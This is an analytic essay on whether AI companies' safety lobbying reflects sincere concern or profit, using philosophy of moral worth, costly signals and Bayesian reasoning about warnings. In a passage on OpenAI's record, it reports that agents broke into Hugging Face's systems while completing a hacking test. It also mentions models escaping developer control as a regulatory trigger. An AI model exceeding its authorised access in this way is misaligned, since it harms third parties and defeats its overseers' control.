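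Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess answer this kind of worry in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) by examining what emotions such as guilt do. A guilty person recognises that she has broken a standard she accepts, keeps her attention on the harm, makes amends and changes her behaviour. A company's reports, budgets and rules can give it a state that functions the same way, even if the company feels nothing. Björnsson and Hess conclude that such a company can be a full moral agent.

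Caring might work in the same way. A company would care about bank customers if it looked for dangers to them without waiting for complaints, spent money on reducing those dangers, and carried on after the people who started the work had left. But Corliss might do all this in a market where companies lose customers by staying silent about dangers, so its concern would also have to continue when it was no longer profitable.

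Some theories of moral worth don't require warm feelings. Kant's grieving helper earned credit without feeling sympathy, so a Kantian can't refuse a company credit merely because it feels none, though she could object that it has no conscience with which to recognise a duty. On Arpaly's theory, credit depends on how much an agent cares, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a state without feeling is caring or only resembles it. That doubt matters less for blame than for moral worth. Blame can make a company compensate people and change its rules, and a company needs only the states that Björnsson and Hess describe to respond in this way. Moral worth is a judgement about the agent's concern for others, so it matters more whether that concern is real.

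### If only people have motives

If Velasquez is right, "Anthropic deserves credit" can only mean that some people there deserve it. The founders are the obvious candidates, because they decide what the company asks for. A member of the policy staff who took the job because she was worried about biological weapons can earn credit too, as Marta did. A colleague who writes an equally good briefing only for the salary earns none. An investor who bought shares hoping to sell them for more also earns none, even if the money paid for the campaign, but one who accepted a lower return so that the company could afford to campaign might earn some.

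It is also possible that nobody at the company earns any credit. One manager might approve a letter supporting a good law because he wants headlines, another because she wants a promotion, and a third because he doesn't feel like arguing. The letter would be just as useful, but none of them would have approved it for the sake of the people the law would protect.

Suppose Keswick, another invented AI company, campaigns for a law if either its founder or its largest investor asks. Ines, the founder, is frightened by test results and asks for a good safety law to prevent a disaster. The same morning, Robert, the investor, asks for the same law because he expects it to earn Keswick $15 million. Neither knows about the other's request.

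Keswick's campaign is overdetermined, but neither Ines nor Robert has mixed motives. On the reasons-based accounts, Ines earns full credit and Robert earns none. Her credit isn't reduced by the fact that Robert would have started the campaign anyway, just as someone who jumps into a river to save a child deserves full credit even if a paid lifeguard was about to jump. Even Herman, who would deny credit to Dunmore's directors because they acted on both motives, could give Ines credit if she asked from duty.

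If Keswick itself can have motives, French would look for them in its policies. If its policy is to support laws that protect the public, it campaigned for safety, and Robert's hopes are as irrelevant as the bribe was in the Gulf Oil case. If its policy is to maximise returns, it campaigned for profit, regardless of what Ines feared. If it has both policies, its motives are mixed like Dunmore's, and the philosophers disagree about it in the same way.

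Now suppose that Ines and Robert must both agree. Keswick then needs both motives to act, as Ellery did. Ellery's directors deserved only some credit because they cared too little to pay for the campaign themselves, but Ines cares as much as before and has only lost the power to act alone. So showing that a company wouldn't have supported a law without the money doesn't show that its founder's concern was weak.

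Keswick's files might not help the critic either. Ines could win Robert's vote with a memo that mentions only the $15 million, and anyone who read it later would conclude she was after money. A greedy founder could just as easily write a memo about safety.

### What the legal forms add

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains. Anthropic's directors must weigh the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects, and the company's stated public benefit, according to the share prospectus quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. So if Paul, who believed that his only duty was to the shareholders, sat on Anthropic's board, he would be wrong about the law. But Delaware law, which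 governs the company, allows only shareholders to sue the directors for failing to strike this balance. The legal form permits directors to act out of concern for strangers but can't make them have that concern.

Anthropic's prospectus describes safety as both a cost and a source of profit. In a draft, Anthropic warns that its decisions may "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also tells investors that managing safety risks poorly could hurt its brand and results.

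The directors of Farrow and Dunmore could have signed such a document. Even Corliss's might have, because warnings in a prospectus help protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders. In its prospectus, Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but says it can't assure anyone that it will achieve that purpose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz argues the company plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business. If that's right, the prospectus could make Anthropic look *more* commercial than it is.

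Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees vote through a share that earns them nothing. They directly elect three of the seven directors, Boston 25 News reports. Shareholders elect three more, and the founders control that vote because one special share gives them 50.1% of the votes. The trustees nominate the seventh director, but the nominee needs approval from a board committee that the founders will probably control. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule them. The Trust may keep people who want only profit off the board, but the founders still have most of the control over what Anthropic asks for.

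The founders have a large stake in the company's success. Amodei's roughly 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and the founders together sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave Amodei about $4 billion from his shares. The promise makes greed a less likely motive, but a founder who wants to fund charities also has a reason to want a high share price. Wanting money for malaria nets is much better than wanting it for a yacht, but on Arpaly's account neither desire would earn the founder credit for supporting a safety law, because neither is a concern for the people the law protects.

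The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and can appoint and replace its directors, under a reorganisation described in the company's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The Foundation received about a quarter of the shares, so it gains when OpenAI profits, whereas Anthropic's trustees do not gain when Anthropic profits. Delaware's attorney general accepted the plan on terms that require directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' finances, when deciding safety and security questions. Whether lobbying for a safety law counts as such a decision is debatable. The requirement resembles Herman's view, because directors must act on one motive even if they have two. But a director could vote for profit and cite the mission, and the minutes would not reveal the real motive.

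### The selection argument

Some critics think that profit explains the advocacy, regardless of what the founders feel or the legal documents require. Training frontier models takes enormous sums, which come from investors and cloud providers who expect a return. A company whose safety advocacy lost money would lose their support and fall behind, so the companies still at the frontier must be the ones whose advocacy pays.

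OpenAI's history lends this some support. In 2023 its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. They fired Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. Five days later he was back, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. Even without a duty to make money, the directors couldn't defy the people who supplied OpenAI's money and labour.

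Even so, the argument rests on a confusion between why certain companies exist and why each of them speaks. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a similar distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Suppose a school admits children to a room only if they can read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any particular child can. To explain her ability, we would have to ask about her parents and teachers. Likewise, investors may determine which companies survive to warn about AI, but that doesn't explain why Amodei wrote his essays. He may have written them out of fear and been lucky that investors didn't mind.

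Companies also have more freedom to forgo profit than the argument implies. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian pointed out that a company survives by making some profit, whatever its motives, and doesn't have to maximize it. A company with a popular coding tool can therefore afford a campaign that loses money. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand at the end of June, by Mowshowitz's account, and its shareholders can't outvote its founders. But the Los Angeles Times puts its commitments to buy chips and computing at roughly $500 billion, so it can't ignore its revenue for long.

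Competition also left room for different positions on SB 53 in 2025, since Anthropic, which supported the bill, and the competitors that didn't publicly support it all stayed at the frontier. A year may be too short for a company's position to hurt it commercially. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei told Fortune that commercial success follows from the goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can control and understand. If he is right, a sincere company can survive easily, but so can one that pursues safety only because customers like it.

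Sober's distinction is less helpful when a company keeps adjusting what it says. Suppose a policy team publishes ten warnings and repeats the ones customers like. The company promotes the people who wrote them, and colleagues who wanted to give less profitable warnings gradually leave. After a few years, profit explains both why the company survived and why it gives the warnings it does. Everyone still on the team might believe every word, and each could earn credit for speaking out of concern. But if the company has a motive of its own, that motive is profit, because its warnings change with customers' tastes rather than with the danger.

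## How to tell which motive is doing the work

On most accounts of moral worth, credit depends on which motive moved the agent. While a safety warning is both true and profitable, a sincere company and one that only gives the warnings its customers like will behave alike, so an outsider can't tell which is which. If the warning starts to cost sales, the second company will drop it, while the sincere one might carry on. To apply these accounts to a real company, we have to find occasions when safety and profit required different actions, and see what it did.

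### Where safety and profit part

Corliss's directors wanted only money, while Dunmore's would also have given up as much as $12 million for the sake of the bank customers. Both companies lobbied for the testing law, which cost each of them $10 million and earned each $15 million. If the law had earned each company only $4 million, Corliss would not have lobbied for it, but Dunmore still would have, losing $6 million.

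Dunmore's request would then have been a **costly signal**, an act that reveals something about an agent because an agent of another kind would find it too expensive. A ten-year guarantee on a washing machine works like this, because a manufacturer whose machines break after two years can't afford to offer one. A high price isn't enough by itself. Let c be the cost of an act, b the commercial benefit the company expects from it, and v the most it would pay for the gain in safety alone. A purely commercial company acts only if b is greater than c, and one that also cares about safety acts if b + v is greater than c. The act therefore distinguishes them only when

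b < c < b + v

Dunmore's figures are 4 < 10 < 16 under the less profitable law. Under the original law, b (15) exceeded c (10), so the request revealed nothing.

The benefit that matters is the one the company expected when it decided. A greedy company that backs a law in the hope of profit and then loses money has miscalculated rather than made a sacrifice. Silence is also weaker evidence of indifference than it seems, because Dunmore would have kept quiet too if the lobbying had cost $20 million, even though its directors cared just as much. As Isserow argued, what people would do in other circumstances is evidence of their motive, but it isn't what makes them deserve credit.

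### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, published a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list and summarises Amodei's answers to it.

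| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on faster AI research, and Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business that began before he called for a slower pace |
| A weaker Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate compliance document that doesn't bind Anthropic's internal use of models | The company needed the flexibility |
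| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on misconfiguration, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill overriding some state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Buying chips and signing computing deals is weak evidence of motive, because any company that wanted to stay at the frontier would do both, whatever it wanted to do there. Several of the other items are better evidence.

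Amodei begins with California's SB 53, which Anthropic backed in September 2025, when no other large AI company had done so, according to KQED. The law required little new of Anthropic, which was already publishing similar safety policies. Amodei says the real risk was political, and events earlier that year support him. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that Anthropic was annoying the White House by lobbying Congress against a federal ban on state AI regulation, while other AI companies sought closer ties with the government. Amodei then called the ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times, as quoted in Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. A company interested only in profit would probably have kept quiet, since the ban would have spared it state rules for ten years.

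The biology safeguards are even better evidence. Anthropic's filters block so many innocent questions that biologists joke about them, and Amodei says competitors win customers by advertising looser filters. A selfish company would want some protection, since it could be ruined if its model assisted a biological attack. But it would have little reason to be much stricter than its competitors, who face the same danger. The strictness also costs Anthropic business every day, in a field where it particularly wants customers. Outsiders can test whether Anthropic's filters are stricter by asking several companies' models the same harmless questions, though only Anthropic knows how much business it has lost.

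Anthropic's motive for delaying Mythos is harder to identify. It had models of this class in February 2026 and released them generally in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattack. Until then, only a few partners working on defence could use them. Amodei says this probably used up much of a lead of several months. By October, Anthropic itself was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, so the months it spent waiting were valuable. But a company that cared only about profit might have waited too, for fear of lawsuits from everyone whose software the model helped to break into. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

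Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries, and Amodei believes it is the only frontier company that does. This policy certainly loses Anthropic revenue. But he says it is meant to avoid helping China's military and intelligence services, so the motive may be patriotism more than concern about dangerous AI. His support for chip export controls is weaker evidence of a noncommercial motive, because the controls also hold back Chinese competitors, even if they annoy suppliers Anthropic depends on.

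### The pledge and the leaked bill

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the conditions under which the company will release frontier models. Earlier versions committed the company not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, drops that commitment. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic reasoned that following the rule blindly wouldn't make the world safer while competitors pressed on.

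Dropping the pledge is consistent with either motive. A purely commercial company would have dropped it as soon as keeping it looked expensive, but a sincere one could also have dropped it if it thought that stopping would only leave the field to careless competitors. Dropping it does make the original promise weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company gives up almost nothing by promising to stop until the time comes to stop, and in the meantime the promise attracts recruits and goodwill. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but says that people had relied on the promise. The new policy still provides for a risk report every three to six months and for sign-off by senior executives and the board. In his second article on the policy, Mowshowitz calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

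The draft bill is more revealing because Anthropic didn't write it for the public. Politico obtained it on 16 October, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes the provisions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

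Calvin complained that this might make it harder than under existing law to get a court order against a dangerous model. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him and several other critics, and concludes that Anthropic's policy team put its business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before the House.

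Bullock also suggested an innocent reason for the high bar, which is to stop a president who dislikes a particular AI company from abusing the power to shut down its models. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* recounts. A company with commercial motives would want a high bar to protect its sales, but one that sincerely cared about safety might also want it, to protect itself from a vindictive president.

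But distrust of the president can't explain everything in the draft. Calvin pointed to a provision that appeared to stop states from suspending a dangerous model. A company that distrusted Washington but cared about safety should have wanted the states to keep that power. Anthropic's wording is what we would expect from a company that wanted as few people as possible to be able to stop its products. The wording may have been a mistake, since Bullock found several errors in the text.

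Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had meant any override of state law to be narrow and would revise the language. Mowshowitz prints the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that states should keep an important role in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model, which is not clearly the same as letting a state order the shutdown. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model, and would make companies report a model that escaped containment and reached outside systems. Mowshowitz calls the court's power over internal use a big improvement. Anthropic had offered lawmakers these burdens in private, where they could do little for its public reputation.

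As a whole, this record is similar to the one Dunmore would leave, because Dunmore's directors cared about safety up to a limit. It doesn't fit Corliss, or a company that would accept any loss for safety. Profit alone is a poor explanation for the strict biology filters and for the opposition to the ban on state laws, but it is a good explanation for much of the draft bill.

### Liability and state law as predictions

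Critics can easily attribute a company's past conduct to greed, but they take more of a risk when they predict what it will do next. In September, Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". If their plan was meant to protect their companies, we would expect them to have asked for a federal law that shielded them from lawsuits and stricter state rules.

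The prediction about liability has failed so far. Cimino said the October draft preserved state common law on liability. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that regulation shouldn't weaken existing tort liability (the law under which injured people sue for compensation), and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from such claims. Mowshowitz quotes the passage and strongly agrees. Amodei does want companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care. That is cheaper for them than strict liability, which American law applies to some defective products and which makes the seller pay even if it was careful. But he was defending the existing rules, and a company determined to protect itself would have asked for more protection than those rules give.

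The prediction was more accurate about state law. Amodei had set Anthropic's June framework as the minimum for overriding state law. Alex Bores, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, observed that the October draft was weaker than that framework but still overrode state law. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

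His change of position in November is weaker evidence of sincerity than his opposition to the federal ban in 2025. By November, critics had already attacked the draft, and the Democrats, who mostly resist such overrides, were about to take control of Congress, so Anthropic gave up something it might not have gotten anyway. In 2025 the House had passed the ban and the president supported the bill that contained it, so opposing it was risky. Better evidence will come when Congress offers the companies a weak federal law that overrides strong state ones, and they have to say whether they want it.

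### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's earlier lobbying counts against the sincerity of its safety advocacy. In 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and it argued against putting general-purpose models in the EU AI Act's "high-risk" category, which carries strict rules but not a ban. TIME published the documents in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The European rules were close to becoming law and could have cost OpenAI money, while Congress was not close to passing a licensing law. A purely commercial company could easily have taken both positions. A sincere company could have too, if it thought GPT-3 harmless and its successors dangerous, but that belief wouldn't explain why OpenAI wanted to keep general-purpose models as a class out of the high-risk category.

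OpenAI had another chance in 2024 with California's SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, but opposed it and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier safety instead. Anthropic pressed for amendments that reduced the state's power to act before any harm occurred, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic's position was more helpful than OpenAI's, but its request to limit action before a disaster resembles the high threshold in its own draft two years later.

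While California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom asking the state to treat a company as compliant if it had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had already done both, so the state law would have added little or nothing to its duties. It also asked California to spare small developers, saying that large firms can absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". A company trying to burden small rivals wouldn't have asked for that, so the letter fits the simpler commercial motive of avoiding costs.

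By July 2026 OpenAI was praising the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) hoped that states would copy one another until they had a national standard in practice. He warned them against "policy creep" and against doing their own highly technical reviews. OpenAI gave up little by praising laws that had already passed and asking other states to go no further. Lehane may well be right that a single standard would be safer, but a large company would also want one if it could no longer hope to avoid having any standard.

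OpenAI's pauses must have cost more. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. The Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. A purely commercial company might have made the same decisions, because eight states were suing OpenAI to stop it testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and, as Sacks pointed out, customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. But a company that cared only about revenue might have taken a chance on the release.

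Anthropic says no safety incident caused the delay in training its next model. If so, it had less commercial reason to wait than OpenAI did. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But outsiders know about the delay only from Anthropic. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see training start. Anthropic had meanwhile released new models ten days before its share listing. The blog still argues that some delay took place, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

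Opponents of regulation deserve the same scrutiny. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then took back $25 million, according to a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes. Meta may have changed its mind about safety rules, but a company that still opposed them would also stop paying for a campaign that wasn't working.

### Sacks's challenge to slow down alone

Sacks proposed his own divergence test in the same September post, which Townhall reprints at length. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and should slow down without waiting for permission if their unreleased models frighten them. If they refused, he argued, everyone would know that their plan was a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop".

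Companies reply that stopping alone cedes ground to others. Suppose laboratory A is three months ahead of laboratory B and stops for six months. B catches up after three months and then starts to advance the frontier, so A's pause delays the frontier by only three months and puts B in the lead. If B is also more careless, A may have made things worse. A company could therefore be sincere when it gives this reason for refusing to stop alone.

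But A could have stopped for nearly three months without losing its lead, and a larger lead would let it wait longer. If Sacks is right that the two companies are pulling away from everyone else, they could achieve a lot by stopping together. He told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", yet he also told them to stop pretending that they needed relief from antitrust law. Antitrust law exists to prevent the sort of agreement in which two dominant competitors hold back a product, so they have some reason to want the government involved.

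The challenge is also an unfair test of motive, because neither response could have counted as sincere. Sacks said in the same post that slowing down was good business. By that reasoning, a company that slowed down would only be serving its customers, and one that refused would be exposed as a fraud.

One can still reasonably ask how far a company goes when it can act alone. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, while it wants the law to require 60 to 90. A sincere company might choose the shorter wait to protect a small lead, but so might a commercially motivated company that wanted credit for waiting. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Nobody outside the company can say what would convince it of that, so for now the promise doesn't require Anthropic to give anything up.

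### Why the test stays inconclusive

Outsiders can't measure b in the inequality for a costly signal, because it includes the future value of a good reputation. Suppose strict biology filters cost a company $200 million a year in lost sales, but its reputation for strictness wins $250 million of business from banks and hospitals. Someone who knew only the first figure would mistake the filters for a sacrifice. Nobody outside the company has the second figure, and the directors may only be guessing at it.

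Amodei's strategy makes the motives harder to tell apart. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is a sensible way to spread good behaviour, and it works by making safety profitable. The better it works, the less often Anthropic has to choose between safety and profit, and the less anyone can learn about its motives from its actions.

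Almost any act can also be redescribed to suit the other motive. Amodei concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision on his list, and a defender can likewise find a safety motive for the decisions on Calvin's. The "race to the top" works best if Anthropic leads the industry, so computing deals, faster research and higher revenue can all count as means to safety. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that people read Amodei's September essay as everything from marketing for the share listing to a plan that was nowhere near enough. No decision can test a theory of motive that fits every possible decision. To avoid this, critics and defenders would have to say in advance what would change their minds, as Sacks in effect did on liability.

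Asking the executives wouldn't settle the matter even if they answered honestly. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. An executive comparing two safety rules might likewise find the arguments for the profitable one more convincing and never notice why. Kant thought even the strictest self-examination couldn't rule out a secret impulse of self-love behind what looked like duty.

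People can also judge their own motives too harshly. An executive who keeps telling investors that safety is good for business may come to believe he is more mercenary than he is.

Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, and in 2023 he asked the Senate for a system of testing and auditing, as The American Conservative notes. He can't have started worrying in order to protect Anthropic, which he hadn't yet founded. But people's reasons for holding a belief can change, and an interest in Anthropic's success could now be one of his without his knowing it.

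## Whether self-interest discredits the warning as evidence

A senator voting on an AI law has to decide how far Amodei's warnings should change her opinion of the danger, even though nobody has worked out what motivates him. His financial interest is relevant, but how relevant depends on what he asks her to take on trust.

### Arguments and testimony

A listener can assess an argument for herself by checking whether its premises are true and support its conclusion, whoever makes it. When she accepts testimony, she relies on the speaker's word, so it matters whether he knows the facts and reports them honestly. Halden's warning about boilers, given without supporting evidence, was testimony, whereas measurements that any laboratory could repeat would have been part of an argument.

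Logicians consider it a fallacy, called the circumstantial *ad hominem*, to reject a claim merely because the speaker stands to gain from it. An example is "Amodei would profit from this law, so AI isn't dangerous." President Trump's version, according to the Los Angeles Times, is that talk of risks to humanity is a "hoax" designed to help China. A warning could help China and still be true. But it is not a fallacy to conclude that, because Amodei would profit if people believed him, his word alone can't establish what an unreleased model can do. That conclusion is about how far to trust his word, and his interest is directly relevant to that.

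*Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by the regulatory adviser Eric Miller, questions Amodei's motives and also objects to the proposals themselves. Miller asks for "a modicum of skepticism" about the motives of someone with so much at stake, which is reasonable. He also argues that American export controls on chips led China to spend billions on a chip industry that now competes with America's. Whether that objection is sound doesn't depend on what Amodei wants. Miller also says that a ten-person startup couldn't cope with rules on Anthropic's scale. Readers can check this against the June proposal without knowing who pays Miller. The proposal exempts developers with modest revenue and research budgets.

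An advocate's self-interest can still be a reason to treat a sound argument with care. An advocate who knows five facts on each side can present only the five that help him without saying anything false. A listener who checks those five still hasn't heard the others, so she should look harder for them when he has a lot to gain. She should also watch for premises that only he can vouch for. In the argument "Our next model will be able to design a virus, so Congress must act this year," the first half is testimony from the model's developer.

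Companies that comment on AI rules tend to give officials less to check than other commenters do. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources from 2,664 public comments to American agencies on 40 AI matters. At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study counted sources but didn't judge their quality. A company may also describe its own tests without citing anything, but then officials have to take its word for the results.

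### What a warning is worth

A listener can work out how much to discount a warning by putting numbers on her suspicions. In this invented example, she thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is serious before any company speaks. She also thinks a company could be either sincere or strategic. A sincere company has a 90% chance of warning if the danger is serious and a 10% chance if it isn't, since it sometimes misjudges. A strategic company always warns, because warnings are good for business.

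A warning's strength as evidence depends on its **likelihood ratio**, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is serious than if it isn't. Someone who sees a 30% chance of serious danger has odds of 3 to 7, which she multiplies by this ratio after a warning. Suppose a sincere company would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is serious and 0.1 if it isn't, while a strategic company would always warn. If she is certain the company is sincere, the ratio is 9, and her odds become 27 to 7, or a 79% chance. If she is certain it is strategic, the ratio is 1, and her estimate stays at 30%. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she averages their probabilities of warning to get 0.95 if the danger is serious and 0.55 if it isn't, and her estimate rises to 43%.

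A warning is stronger evidence when giving it loses the company sales. Suppose that, because of those lost sales, a strategic company gives the warning only 20% of the time, whether or not the danger is serious. At even odds, her estimate now rises to 61%.

| Her view of the company | Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate after a warning |
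|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly sincere | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 79% |
| Even odds | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 43% |
| Certainly strategic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Even odds, costly warning | 0.55 | 0.15 | 3.7 | 61% |

The warning should also change her opinion of the company. She thinks the danger is probably not serious, so she expects a sincere company to warn only about a third of the time and a strategic one to warn every time. Her estimate of the chance that this company is sincere should fall from 50% to 25% after a free warning but rise to 63% after a costly one. So people who grow more cynical each time a new company issues a free warning may be reasoning well, as long as they don't also conclude that the danger is smaller than they used to think.

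### When a warning should reassure

When a company loses nothing by issuing a warning, suspicion of its motives can lower a reader's estimate of the danger towards 30% but never below it. Learning that the company profits from the warning weakens the warning as evidence, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. Someone who trusted Anthropic completely and then read about the founders' shares should lower their estimate from 79% to 43% or, at the lowest, 30%.

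This result needs three assumptions. Sincere companies must warn more often when the danger is serious. Strategic companies must warn at least as often when it is serious as when it isn't. And the chance that a company is strategic mustn't depend on whether the danger is serious. Let s be the chance that the company is sincere, and let t₁ and t₀ be the chances that a strategic company warns when the danger is serious and when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then

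(0.9s + t₁(1 − s)) / (0.1s + t₀(1 − s))

This is greater than 1 whenever s is above zero and t₁ is at least as large as t₀.

But t₁ could be smaller than t₀. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer because the truth would have hurt sales. An AI company might similarly keep quiet about a real danger that could get its model banned, and talk up an imaginary one that makes the model sound powerful. Suppose a strategic company warns with probability 0.4 if the danger is serious (t₁) and 0.95 if it isn't (t₀), and the listener thinks only one company in five is sincere. The overall chance of a warning is then 0.50 if the danger is serious and 0.78 if it isn't, so hearing one should lower her estimate that the danger is serious from 30% to about 22%. She would have to think the company had at least a 41% chance of being sincere before its warning stopped lowering her estimate.

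Critics who treat the warnings as a sign that AI is safe have to believe that companies are more likely to issue them when AI is safe than when it is dangerous. This is more plausible for talk of a distant superintelligence than for a company's admission that its own agents broke into somebody else's systems, which invites lawsuits. A company that fears a ruinous catastrophe also has more reason to warn when one is likely, which would make warnings more likely when AI is dangerous.

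The assumption about how common strategic companies are would have to be much further from the truth to change the conclusion. If strategic companies always warn, a warning would be evidence against serious danger only if sincere companies were more than nine times as common in a world with serious danger as in one without it.

### Cheap talk

A company that always warns is ignoring the facts, but most companies probably take some notice of them. Economists call a message **cheap talk** if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things. In the model, the speaker knows some quantity and sends a message about it, and the listener then chooses an action that affects them both. The speaker in effect reveals only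 which of several ranges the quantity falls in, and communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

In a standard example, the danger lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and only the company knows the level. The government wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger. The company always wants the rules 10 points stricter, perhaps because strict rules hurt its competitors. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants. If the government believed exact figures, the company would report a danger of 50 as 60. The government would learn to subtract 10, the company would start reporting 70, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

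The company can still credibly tell the government whether the danger is above or below 30. If it says "below", the government sets the strictness at 15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", at 65. A company that sees a danger of exactly 30 wants a strictness of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't care which it says. If it sees less danger, it prefers 15, and if it sees more, it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie.

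If the company wanted rules only 1 point stricter than the government did, its messages could distinguish seven ranges. If it wanted them at least 25 points stricter, its messages could convey nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describes the two extremes. A speaker who wants exactly what the listener wants can reveal everything, while one whose interests directly oppose the listener's can convey no more than babbling would.

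The interests of AI companies and the public partly overlap, since neither wants a catastrophe but they differ over who should pay to prevent one. That makes a company more believable on whether there is a serious danger than on where to put the threshold. Anthropic's view that frontier models need outside testing could be good evidence even if its choice of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold is not, because that figure also affects which competitors have to comply.

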